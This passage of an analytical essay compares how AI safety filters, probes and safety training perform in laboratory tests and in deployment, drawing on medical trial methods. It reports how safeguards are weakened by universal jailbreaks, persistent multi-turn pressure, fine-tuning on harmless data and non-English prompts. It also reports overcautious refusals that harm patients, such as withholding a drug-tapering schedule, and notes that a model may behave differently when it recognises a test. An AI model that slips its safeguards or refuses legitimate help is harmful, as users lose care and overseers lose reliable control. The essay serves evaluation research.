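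| Go4Fun (children, obesity) | Fall in heart rate after exercise, beats per minute | 17.9 | 4.6 | 26% | No |
| HDHK (fathers and children) | Fathers' extra steps per day | 2,139 | 1,258 | 59% | Yes |
| HDHK | Children's extra steps per day | 1,228 | 1,625 | 132% | Yes |
| HeLP-her (women) | Score for managing one's own activity | 0.24 | 0.06 | 25% | Yes |
| SCORES (schoolchildren) | Extra active minutes per day | 5.7 | 2.0 | 34% | Yes |
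| SCORES | Extra active minutes during school | 4.1 | 2.9 | 71% | Yes |

The median share kept was 59%. Lane and colleagues cite an earlier review of obesity programmes that found a median of 51%. They also cite a review of crime prevention programmes, but describe its median of 55% as the share lost in one passage and as the share kept in another.

CHAMPS and Go4Fun are the weakest comparisons. Neither had a control group at scale, so Lane and colleagues compared how much participants changed in the first trial with how much they changed at scale. Some of each change might have happened anyway, for instance because people are more active in summer, so these figures lack an equivalent of *H*₀. Go4Fun's follow-up was also shorter, at 10 weeks compared with six months in the first trial. Without these two programmes, the median share kept rises to 69%.

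The controlled comparisons are noisy as well. In the first SCORES trial, neither measure in the table was statistically significant at six months, so the shares of 34% and 71% are each a ratio of two uncertain numbers. HDHK apparently worked worse at scale for fathers and better for their children, which may be chance. The review also included a programme only if its first trial had a significant result, so some of the first results were probably lucky, as with the published nudges. Lane and colleagues did not correct for this, so the true penalty may be smaller than 41%.

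The designers of EuroFIT, HDHK, SCORES and Go4Fun planned for large-scale delivery from the start. Lane and colleagues observe that such programmes tended to lose less of their effect. That is plausible, but Go4Fun lost about three-quarters of its effect, and six pairs are too few to settle the question.

### Pilots with features that do not survive

Some features of a small study make the result look better and then disappear when the study grows. An inventor who delivers the treatment in person to 30 patients cannot do so for 3,000. Obesity researchers named such features "risk of generalizability biases", and von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024), in *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, checked whether they also matter in research on smoking, alcohol, violence between people and sexually transmitted infections. They defined seven, each a difference between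 the pilot and the larger trial:

- the expertise of the people who deliver the intervention
- the support they get in delivering it
- the setting
- the people who receive it
- the number and length of contacts
- how long the intervention lasts
- the way researchers measure the outcome

They analysed 47 pairs of a pilot and a larger trial of the same or a refined intervention, with 156 effects in total. To put different outcomes on one scale, they divided each difference between treated and untreated people by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's outcomes vary. The effect fell by an average of 0.38 standard deviations where the pilot had one of the seven features and the larger trial did not, by 0.24 where neither had any of them, and by 0.19 where the larger trial kept the feature.

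Losing such a feature is therefore associated with an extra fall of about 0.14. This is in the expected direction, but the estimates are imprecise and von Klinggraeff and colleagues call the difference small. The 0.24 is more striking, because larger trials kept only 33–49% of the pilot's effect even in pairs with none of the seven features. Something else must account for much of the loss. Researchers may have left some features out of their reports. Selective reporting may also contribute, and von Klinggraeff and colleagues warn that pilots may be especially prone to it, since a strong pilot result helps to win a grant for the larger trial.

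Delivery by the research team was the only feature that preserved the whole effect. When the researchers delivered the intervention in both studies, the larger trial kept 104% of the pilot's effect. The number of pairs is small, but this suggests that inventors may be unusually good at delivering what they invented. That does not justify letting them run the larger trial, because the result would still not apply to anyone else.

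### Scoring a trial and studying its delivery

Before running a trial, researchers can look for these features with PRECIS-2, which scores how closely a trial resembles routine care. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015) describe the tool in *The PRECIS-2 tool* and developed it with more than 80 trial designers, doctors and policymakers. Loudon and Treweek's team did so partly because they agreed with Schwartz and Lellouch that trials meant to guide practice often end up explanatory by default. Designers first state whether they want an explanatory or a pragmatic trial. They then score nine features of the trial from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) and change the design where the scores conflict with their stated purpose.

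*An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design* sorts the nine features into three groups. Eligibility, recruitment and setting describe who takes part and where. Organisation, flexibility in delivery and flexibility in adherence describe the resources behind the treatment and how strictly staff and patients must follow the plan. Follow-up, primary outcome and primary analysis describe the data. In a trial of drugs for Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial muscles, a senior hospital specialist had to confirm each patient's diagnosis. A family doctor usually makes that diagnosis alone, so Loudon and colleagues suggest a score of 2 for eligibility.

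The separate scores are more useful than their average. *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?* applied PRECIS-2 to 54 finished trials of treatments for sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age, and added a score for the control group. The average was 2.93, near the middle of the scale. But the trials scored 3.86 for organisation and only 2.28 for eligibility, so they used fairly ordinary staff and resources to treat unusual patients. PRECIS-2 does not predict how much of an effect will remain after scale-up, and a trial that scores 5 for every feature can still be badly run.

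By analogy, a team testing an AI filter could score whether its test requests resemble users' requests (eligibility), whether an ordinary product team could run the filter (organisation), and whether customers are allowed to lower its sensitivity (flexibility in adherence). The primary outcome would score higher if the team counted harmful answers that reached people rather than blocked requests. The primary analysis would score low if it left out every attempt that bypassed the filter.

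Hybrid studies test an intervention's effect and its delivery together. Curran, Landes and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies*, distinguish three types. A type 1 study mainly tests whether the intervention works, while collecting information about what helps or hinders delivery. A type 2 study gives similar weight to testing the intervention and testing a way of delivering it. A type 3 study mainly tests the way of delivering it, while still checking that the intervention works. *Methodological progress note* describes a type 1 trial in which pharmacists counselled patients leaving hospital about their medicines, and researchers also examined why some patients still did not take them as directed.

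Curran and colleagues recommend choosing the type of hybrid study according to how strong the existing evidence is, how much the intervention must change for its new setting, what researchers already know about obstacles to delivery, and whether they have a delivery method ready to test. If nobody has shown that an intervention is safe, a hybrid study may be premature. If its effect is beyond doubt, as with a vaccine that has worked in many populations, researchers need only study delivery. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which funds many of these studies, requires local clinics in type 3 studies to deliver and pay for the intervention themselves, so the inventor has no part in delivering it.

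On these criteria, most AI safety techniques would need a type 1 or type 2 study, because there is little evidence from outside the laboratory. A type 1 study of a filter might switch it on for a random half of customers, count harmful outputs in both halves, and record how many customers changed the filter's settings. If the half with the filter did not have fewer harmful outputs, the researchers would know whether the filter had failed or customers had lowered its settings.

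### The same features in AI safety papers

The seven features have close counterparts in AI safety papers. The matches below are inferences from health research, and nobody seems to have measured how much each feature inflates an AI result.

In research, a method's inventors usually run it themselves, and they know which settings matter and notice when a component breaks. In deployment, a product team has to make the method work inside software that somebody else designed. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents a software library for this purpose, describes the problem for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal computations for signs of, for example, deception. Commercial software processes pieces of many users' requests in a single pass through the model, so it has to match each internal reading to the right request. If the matching is faulty, a probe that scored well in a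 researcher's notebook can fail in a product.

Heavy tuning resembles the extra support that staff receive in a pilot. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) develops Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It combines a probe with a separate filter, using the weighting that let the fewest attacks through on the same test set used for the reported result. Equal weighting did nearly as well, so this choice probably inflated the result only slightly. But a team that tries 50 versions and reports the best is selecting results much as a journal does, within a single paper.

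Many papers also test a small model, because it is cheaper to train and easier to examine. This difference in setting could make a technique look better or worse than it would on a larger model. A larger model may learn to refuse more reliably, but it may also decode a disguised request that a small model would misinterpret.

When a defence is tested on a fixed set of attacks, the test and later use differ in who receives the intervention. Recorded attacks do not change in response to a defence, and the people who wrote them may be less skilled than later attackers. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a dangerous subject. For one version of their system, none of these participants found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all the target questions. Experts outside the paid programme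 did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Test inputs may also be shorter than those in real use. When comparing probes and filters, Cunningham and colleagues cut each recorded exchange to at most 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and conversations with many turns.

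The analogy is limited because the seven features generally inflate the measured effect of a health intervention, whereas a laboratory test of an AI safety technique can be harsher than routine use. Few ordinary users spend 30 hours trying to break a filter. A defence that blocks 80% of expert attacks may block 99% of the casual attacks that make up most misuse, in which case its measured effect would grow after release.

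### A partial pair: Anthropic's filters

The closest thing to a paired study of an AI safety technique measures how often Anthropic's filters refuse requests, not how well they protect. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to each refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of user conversations with a chatbot. The older system checks the user's request and the model's answer separately, while the newer one reads them together when checking the answer. On real traffic from Anthropic's deployed models, the older system refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%.

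Both systems refused less in production than in the laboratory. More importantly, two filters with identical laboratory figures differed almost twofold in production. The comparison does not show how many refusals were mistakes, because some of the refused requests may have been dangerous.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran their final system on production traffic for a month, from December 2025, in a "shadow deployment", which records what a filter would do without letting it affect users. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with 0.38% for the first version of the filters, but the comparison is rough. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) based the 0.38% on 5,000 conversations, so it represents a net increase of only 19 refusals, and chance alone could have produced anything from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The 0.38% also counts conversations rather than queries, and a long conversation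 has many chances to trigger a refusal. Most of the fall came before any of the new techniques were added, since the later paper measured a refusal rate of only 0.073% for the older two-part arrangement.

The evidence on protection comes only from the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues measured protection through red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. The rate fell by almost three-quarters, but this estimate is based on very few weaknesses. If the final system were no better than the older one, red-teamers would find about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and would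 find one or none about 12% of the time. The two systems also guarded different models.

The paper measures refusals both before and after scale-up, but it measures protection only before. It gives no figure comparing harm in production with and without the filters.

### What a paired study of one technique would need

A full study would measure *H*₀ and *H*₁ both in the laboratory and in routine use, with the same definition of harm and the same baseline. For a product that already has safety training, the baseline is a model with the training but without the filter. People who don't know which outputs come from the protected group should judge samples from both groups. Counting only what the filter flagged would miss every harmful output that it failed to recognise.

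*H*₀ in routine use is the hardest quantity to obtain because a company may be unwilling to leave anyone unprotected. One solution is shadow deployment, in which the filter only marks what it would have blocked, existing safeguards stay on, and reviewers check a sample of what the filter didn't mark. But attackers don't respond to a filter that never blocks anything, so this method estimates protection only on the first day. A company could instead switch the filter on for some customers before others, in random order. Attackers could then react, but they could also move to customers who don't have the filter yet, which would make it look better than it is. Assigning large groups of customers together would reduce this problem but not remove it.

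The study must also be large enough, and the published nudges show what happens otherwise. Let *p*₀ be the share of conversations with a harmful output without the filter and *p*₁ the share with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

conversations. Suppose that without the filter one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful output. If the researchers believe a laboratory result of 95%, they will plan for about 91,000 conversations in each group. If the filter really prevents only half of the harm in use, they need about 470,000. With 91,000 they would have less than a one-in-four chance of a significant result, and any significant result would credit the filter with preventing roughly 80% or more. Assigning whole customers instead of single conversations would require larger groups still,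 because one customer's conversations tend to resemble each other.

People other than the inventors should install and run the filter in the routine-use half, at the settings customers choose, and record which version was running and which requests it reached. The researchers should register their plan in advance and publish whatever they find, as the nudge units did internally.

Finally, an independent team should repeat the laboratory test. Techniques usually reach deployment because their first results were good, so those results are likely to be too high. Repeating a drug trial takes years, but a team can rerun an AI test on new attacks in days or weeks. Suppose the invented filter, which stopped 95% of harmful outputs in its first test and 58% in routine use, had stopped 80% in the repeat test. Of the 37-point drop, 15 points would come from an inflated first estimate, and only the other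 22 would be an efficacy–effectiveness gap that better delivery might close.

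## Experiments that change the conditions around an AI safety technique

A full paired study needs a company that will run its product with and without a safeguard and publish the result. Outside researchers can run a cheaper experiment in which they keep the model fixed, change one condition of its use and repeat the same safety test. For example, they might send the test questions through different software or ask them in Swahili instead of English. If nothing else differs, that condition caused any change in the score.

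Most of these experiments test only models that already have safety training, so they measure how the harm with the technique (*H*₁) varies, but not the harm without it (*H*₀), which the new condition may also change. In an invented example, a model answers 90 of 100 dangerous requests in English without safety training and 5 with it. In a language the model knows poorly, it gives 40 usable answers without the training and 10 with it. The trained model gives only 5 more harmful answers in the second language than in English, but the protective effect of the training falls from 85 answers to 30.

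### Scaffolds and question formats

Most safety benchmarks put a question directly to a model and score the reply. Many products instead use a scaffold, software that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered the hypotheses, then put the same questions to six leading models directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The models, in their February 2026 versions, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2.

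Four benchmarks defined what counted as a safe answer. One tests social bias, one tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and one tests sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds. The fourth mixes harmful requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. The three scaffolds were:

- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator
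- multi-agent, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first may revise it once
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the answers

| How the model received the question | Safe answers | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
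| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Gringras decided before the study that a change of 2 points or less would be too small to matter, and the first two scaffolds stayed within that limit. Map-reduce produced one extra failure for every 14 questions (1 ÷ 0.073). In medicine, this figure is called the number needed to harm.

The figure of one extra failure for every 14 questions depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered truthfulness by 19.3 points and the bias score by about 8, left sycophancy almost unchanged, and improved the refusal score by 8.4. The truthfulness and bias benchmarks supplied about 62% of the questions. With all four benchmarks weighted equally, the average loss would have been about 4.7 points, or one extra failure for every 21 questions. The refusal score improved overall, and GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fewer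 harmless requests, but Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of harmful ones, down from 94.4%.

### Why map-reduce scored so badly

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When a model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold and found signs of answer options in 75 of them at the start, but in no more than five of the inputs at any worker position. The workers therefore answered open questions, and the final call, which still had the options, had to match their answers to one of them. A wrong choice at that stage may reflect a bad match rather than a more biased or less truthful model.

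Gringras tested this explanation by giving the options back to every worker for 200 bias and truthfulness questions. Across the five models tested, 854 of 1,000 answers were safe when the models received the questions directly, 681 with ordinary map-reduce, and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered 103 of the 173 lost safe answers, or about 60%. Llama 4 recovered none, while the share for the other four models ranged from 40% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Opus. Some of the recovery may have come from an added instruction to consider the options.

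Part of the 7.3-point loss therefore comes from a change in what the benchmark measured, and a product whose users never ask multiple-choice questions would avoid that part. But a scaffold that drops answer options could also drop a safety instruction, or the sentence that shows a request is dangerous, and a benchmark run without the scaffold would not detect the omission.

Question format mattered even without a scaffold that splits questions. Gringras gave five models 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form:

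| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (independent answers) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Bias (unbiased answers) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A program checked the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences between the two sets of results include any effect of the scoring method as well as the format. The differences are large enough to change which model looks safest. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple-choice form (57% to Opus's 42%), while Opus did best in open-ended form (75% to GPT-5.2's 60%).

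### Averages that hide opposite changes

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average across models by only 0.4 points, but the share of independent answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. A company that relied on the average would learn almost nothing about how map-reduce affected the model it was using.

The multi-agent scaffold's small average effect also hides a trade-off. Some bias questions come with a passage that gives the answer, while others come with a passage that doesn't, so the right answer is "unknown". With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the right answer was "unknown", but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on those where the passage gave the answer. The models had apparently become so wary of stereotypes that they declined to give answers stated in the passage.

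The critic's instructions probably explain much of this. In a follow-up, Gringras ran chains of four model calls that differed only in how strongly the instructions warned about bias. The mildest version changed bias scores by less than 4 points in every model, while the strongest lowered them by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Two companies that "add a safety critic" may therefore be using quite different interventions.

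How a scaffold is implemented matters just as much. On 50 bias questions put to DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered the model's score by 28 points, but a version built with LangChain, a common software framework, lowered it by only 4. In the LangChain version, the workers see the original question. The study's scaffolds were deliberately simple, and its benchmarks don't cover weapons, cyberattacks or deception. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus's results, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points.

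### Fine-tuning and compression

Customers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples, perhaps to make it better at their kind of work. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) recounts. Several teams have since found the same. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two small models, from Meta and Mistral, complied with more harmful requests after training on mathematics problems, sentiment labelling or code.

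Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can undo much of its safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested models that initially complied with none of the harmful requests in a benchmark. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, they complied with more than 52% of the requests, even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the earlier safety training. For one model, picking examples this way reduced compliance from 83% to 54%, still far above the original 0%. Screening the examples for harmful content would not help, because they contain none.

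These results matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune without the developer's knowledge. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can test each one afterwards and keep a separate filter around it. Fine-tuning the model does not change the filter, though this is an inference from how the parts fit together, not a finding of these experiments.

Quantization compresses a model by storing each of its weights with fewer bits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that earlier audits found compression made some models safer and others less safe, depending on the model and the method. The paper's own tests found no clear change in safety at 8 bits. Because safety scores also vary from run to run, the paper compares 4-bit compression with random disturbances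 matched to the compression error, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. It also cites evidence that compression mostly breaks the refusals that were already weakest.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested how often five models refused harmful medical requests at three levels of precision. Without compression, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, so the choice of model mattered more than any compression. Still, two models became substantially less safe at 4 bits. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, lost the least medical knowledge of the five (1.7%). A company that checks only whether a compressed model still answers correctly could easily miss a drop in refusals.

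### Long conversations

Safety tests often consist of one request and one reply, but a real user can keep asking. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured what happens when a simulated hostile user persists. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one about medical advice and one about weapons. A safety classifier judged 85–100% of first replies safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of 51st replies. For every model and request, even a six-reply test would have revealed more than half of the total decline.

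The experiment shows the combined effect of length and pressure. A long, friendly conversation ending in the same request would show the effect of length alone, but the experiment did not include one. The simulated user's messages became less openly harmful over time while the model's replies got worse, so the wording of the latest message cannot fully explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely, but note that the classifier may have missed indirect requests. The sample of two requests is also very small.

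*DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviours linked to users' delusions, has a better design for isolating the effect of conversation length. It gives the model the same messages to answer each time and varies how many earlier messages from the conversation the model sees. It also compares only conversations with the full number of earlier messages available, because otherwise the "long" group would include many that had barely begun.

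The effect of a longer conversation on a model's accuracy depends on the model and on what the added text contains. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested how truthfully models answered yes-or-no questions as conversations grew. Microsoft's Phi-4 became more accurate with length, whatever kind of text the researchers added. Qwen2.5 became less accurate when the added text was misleading, and also less likely to answer that it did not know. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) varied the content instead, by holding the course of a conversation constant and changing whether the distressed user was also delusional. Three models intervened more often for the delusional user and three less often, although all six detected distress about equally well in both versions.

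Some evidence also comes from a deployed product. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company later reported that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, when it announced updates aimed at risk that emerges over time. The 95% figure can't be compared with Salmani and Lewis's results, which come from different models and requests, and from a user who never gives up.

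### Other languages

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. In English, none of the 75 replies was unsafe, compared with 35 of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Each of those five languages had between five and eight unsafe replies. With only 75 requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

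A program translated the requests, and a small AI classifier judged the replies. A poor translation could hide the danger in a request, and the classifier might make more mistakes in Yoruba than in English. As with map-reduce, part of the apparent loss may come from the measurement. Government AI institutes jointly ran a test with stronger checks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that they tested two open-weight models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts, and that people checked the scores an AI model gave. The institutes' report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), assesses the automated scoring separately from the models' safeguards.

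### When safety training causes harm

The worst result in all of these experiments is that a technique stops protecting. A technique can also cause harm itself, which makes *P* negative for the people affected. Doctors call this an adverse effect, and a trial can easily miss one that occurs mainly in patients it did not enrol.

Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. Patients recount a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress so they learn they can bear it. Interrupting to comfort them can reinforce the avoidance the therapy is meant to end. The researchers gave four AI models 250 moments from such sessions and had three other models judge the replies.

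In one scenario, a patient relives a car crash. A reply that follows the therapy asks the patient to rate the distress. Two of the models instead told the patient that they were safe and should take a slow breath. Such interruptions made up more than half of the 866 judgements that a reply was inappropriate. In 274 cases, models mentioned crisis lines or emergency services where they did not belong, and in 49, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite treated the memory as a current emergency. Almost all the replies acknowledged the patient's distress, so a test of empathy would have scored them highly.

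Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, but their experiment can't establish that. It didn't include versions of the models without safety training, so there is no *H*₀, and the models may not have learned this therapy in the first place. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also has safety training, did much better than the others and made only two of the 274 misplaced crisis referrals. This suggests that the problem is how developers train for safety, not safety training itself.

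The measurements are also rough. No patients took part, and the judges disagreed widely about what was therapeutically appropriate. The strictest judge gave an average score of 0.52 out of 1, and the most lenient gave 0.90. Scores fell furthest in scenarios labelled as imminent risk, but there were only six of these. In at least one, the patient was remembering a past hostage-taking, so the label did not always mean present danger.

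A second study, *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), used 22 pairs of medical cases to compare responses to patients with responses to doctors. In one case, a patient has ten days of an anti-anxiety drug left, knows that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned of the danger and suggested where to get an emergency prescription. It gave the doctor a schedule every time.

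All five models that Gringras could compare left out more for patients than for doctors. The average difference was 0.38 on a 0-to-4 scale of harm from omission, or 0.22 when a second AI judge scored the answers. Models were also 13 percentage points less likely to give crucial advice to patients than to doctors when it was advice that safety training might discourage. There was no clear difference for other crucial advice.

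This pattern fits an adverse effect of safety training, but other results are less supportive. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger difference, but found no sign of this among the five models. The paired questions differ in wording and clinical detail as well as in who is asking. Gringras also chose cases in which caution and good care conflict, so the study does not show how often patients are harmed. The second judge gave a zero to most of the responses that the first judge had marked as harmful omissions.

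### A benchmark and the harm it stands for

Even a stable benchmark score may be a poor guide to harm if the benchmark measures something only distantly related to it. Biology is the clearest case. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Many people worried that such models would let beginners do dangerous laboratory work.

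*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

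Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. More of them also succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise wrong advice or know what to ask next, whereas experts write the benchmark questions in technical language.

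The trial does not rule out that AI made a difference, because its results are compatible with AI multiplying the completion rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable.

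The AI models in the trial ran without safety filters, so the trial provides evidence about *H*₀, the harm that a filter would have to prevent. Hong and colleagues' statistical model, which pools all the tasks, estimates that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by about 1.3. Given the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, AI would add roughly two successes per 100 novices. This implies that a filter that blocked every relevant answer could have prevented only those two. A trial would need about 2,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The estimated effect is very uncertain, and it doesn't apply to experts or to newer models.

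### What such trials cost, and how to run them

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a METR account by one of the people who ran it. Leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million to $2.9 million, so METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Time is also an obstacle, because developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks still predict anything. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the weights.

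METR also warns that a trial can underestimate real-world risk. Participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Outside developers may later build tools that make the same model more useful.

Standards for these trials are still new. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts methods from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering into 33 guidelines. Several address problems that drug trials seldom have: the control group may secretly use AI, participants may share what they learn from it, and a developer may update the model during the trial. The guidelines recommend keeping the model version fixed and monitoring which tools each participant uses. They also set a stricter threshold for a new causal claim, *p* < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

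The biology trial meets some of these recommendations but not others. It blocked AI tools for the control group, and only four of the group's 76 members reported occasional use. But it added new models as companies released them, so the treatment changed during the study. This was closer to how people use AI, but it made the result harder to attribute to any one model. Schwartz and Lellouch described the same choice between pragmatic and explanatory designs. Among people who attended nearly every session, AI significantly improved success at growing cells (*p* = 0.025). That result excludes everyone who dropped out, and it would not meet the stricter threshold.

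### How common each condition is

A controlled experiment can show that a condition lowers a safety score, and by how much for a given model and set of questions. The effect on a whole product also depends on how often users meet that condition:

average change = Σ (share of use under each condition × change under that condition)

If 2% of a product's requests passed through a map-reduce scaffold like Gringras's, its 7.3-point loss would lower the average by 0.15 points; if 60% did, the average would fall by 4.4. None of the experiments on scaffolds, fine-tuning, compression, length or language shows what share of requests is made under the condition it tests. The shares must also be weighted by potential harm, as with the coverage of a filter, because people who make dangerous requests may prefer longer conversations or fine-tuned models.

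Conditions also occur together. A customer might fine-tune a model, compress it, put it in a scaffold and offer it to users who write long messages in Hindi. Testing four ways of asking, three levels of precision, three conversation lengths and six languages, each with and without fine-tuning, would mean 432 combinations for a single model. Adding up the losses from each condition is unreliable, since map-reduce alone helped some models and hurt others.

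Hard tests help find failures but are a poor way to estimate how often they occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* states that the company makes its evaluations deliberately difficult and that their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Evaluations also miss some conditions entirely. During limited, monitored use inside the company, an OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the behaviour it had seen.

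## Measuring fidelity, dose and coverage

Experiments on scaffolds, compression and long conversations vary the conditions around a safety technique, but the technique itself stays in place. In ordinary use, it may be missing, altered or only partly applied. *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* (Hasson, 2010) describes an extreme case from a social programme for former offenders, in which only one client in twenty received what the published description promised. Comparing the clients' outcomes with a control group's would have tested a programme that few of them had received as described.

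Evaluators call it a type III error to blame an intervention for a poor result when nobody delivered it as planned. *A modified theoretical framework to assess implementation fidelity* (Pérez, Van der Stuyft and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes intervention failure, where the intervention doesn't work, from implementation failure, where people deploy it incorrectly. Outcome figures look the same in both cases, so evaluators also have to measure delivery.

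### Carroll's framework

Researchers used to list five elements of fidelity: adherence, dose, quality of delivery, participants' responsiveness and the programme's distinguishing features. They disagreed about whether measuring one of them was enough. Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007) reorganised these elements in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, where measuring fidelity means measuring adherence. Adherence has four parts: content (the "active ingredients", such as the drug or the skills taught), frequency, duration and coverage.

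*Measuring implementation fidelity in a cluster-randomized pragmatic trial*, which applies the framework to nursing homes, restates these parts as questions about what staff delivered, to how many residents, how often, and for how long each time. Carroll and colleagues group the last three parts together as "dose". Keeping coverage separate is more useful, because a programme that delivers everything but reaches only half its clients needs a different remedy from one that reaches them all but delivers only half of what was planned.

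Four other factors, called moderators, influence adherence: the intervention's complexity, the support for the people delivering it (manuals, training, feedback), the quality of delivery, and the response of everyone involved, including staff. In one study that Carroll and colleagues cite, family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow detailed, clear recommendations as vague ones. No study had yet measured whether support raised fidelity. Hasson later added two more moderators, the surrounding context and how a programme recruits participants.

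Moderators such as staff training and enthusiasm help to explain a low score, but they cannot replace the score, because staff who have both may still skip half the sessions. At a residential treatment centre for adolescents, the hours staff logged showed that residents got only about half the time in treatment activities that the programme prescribed.

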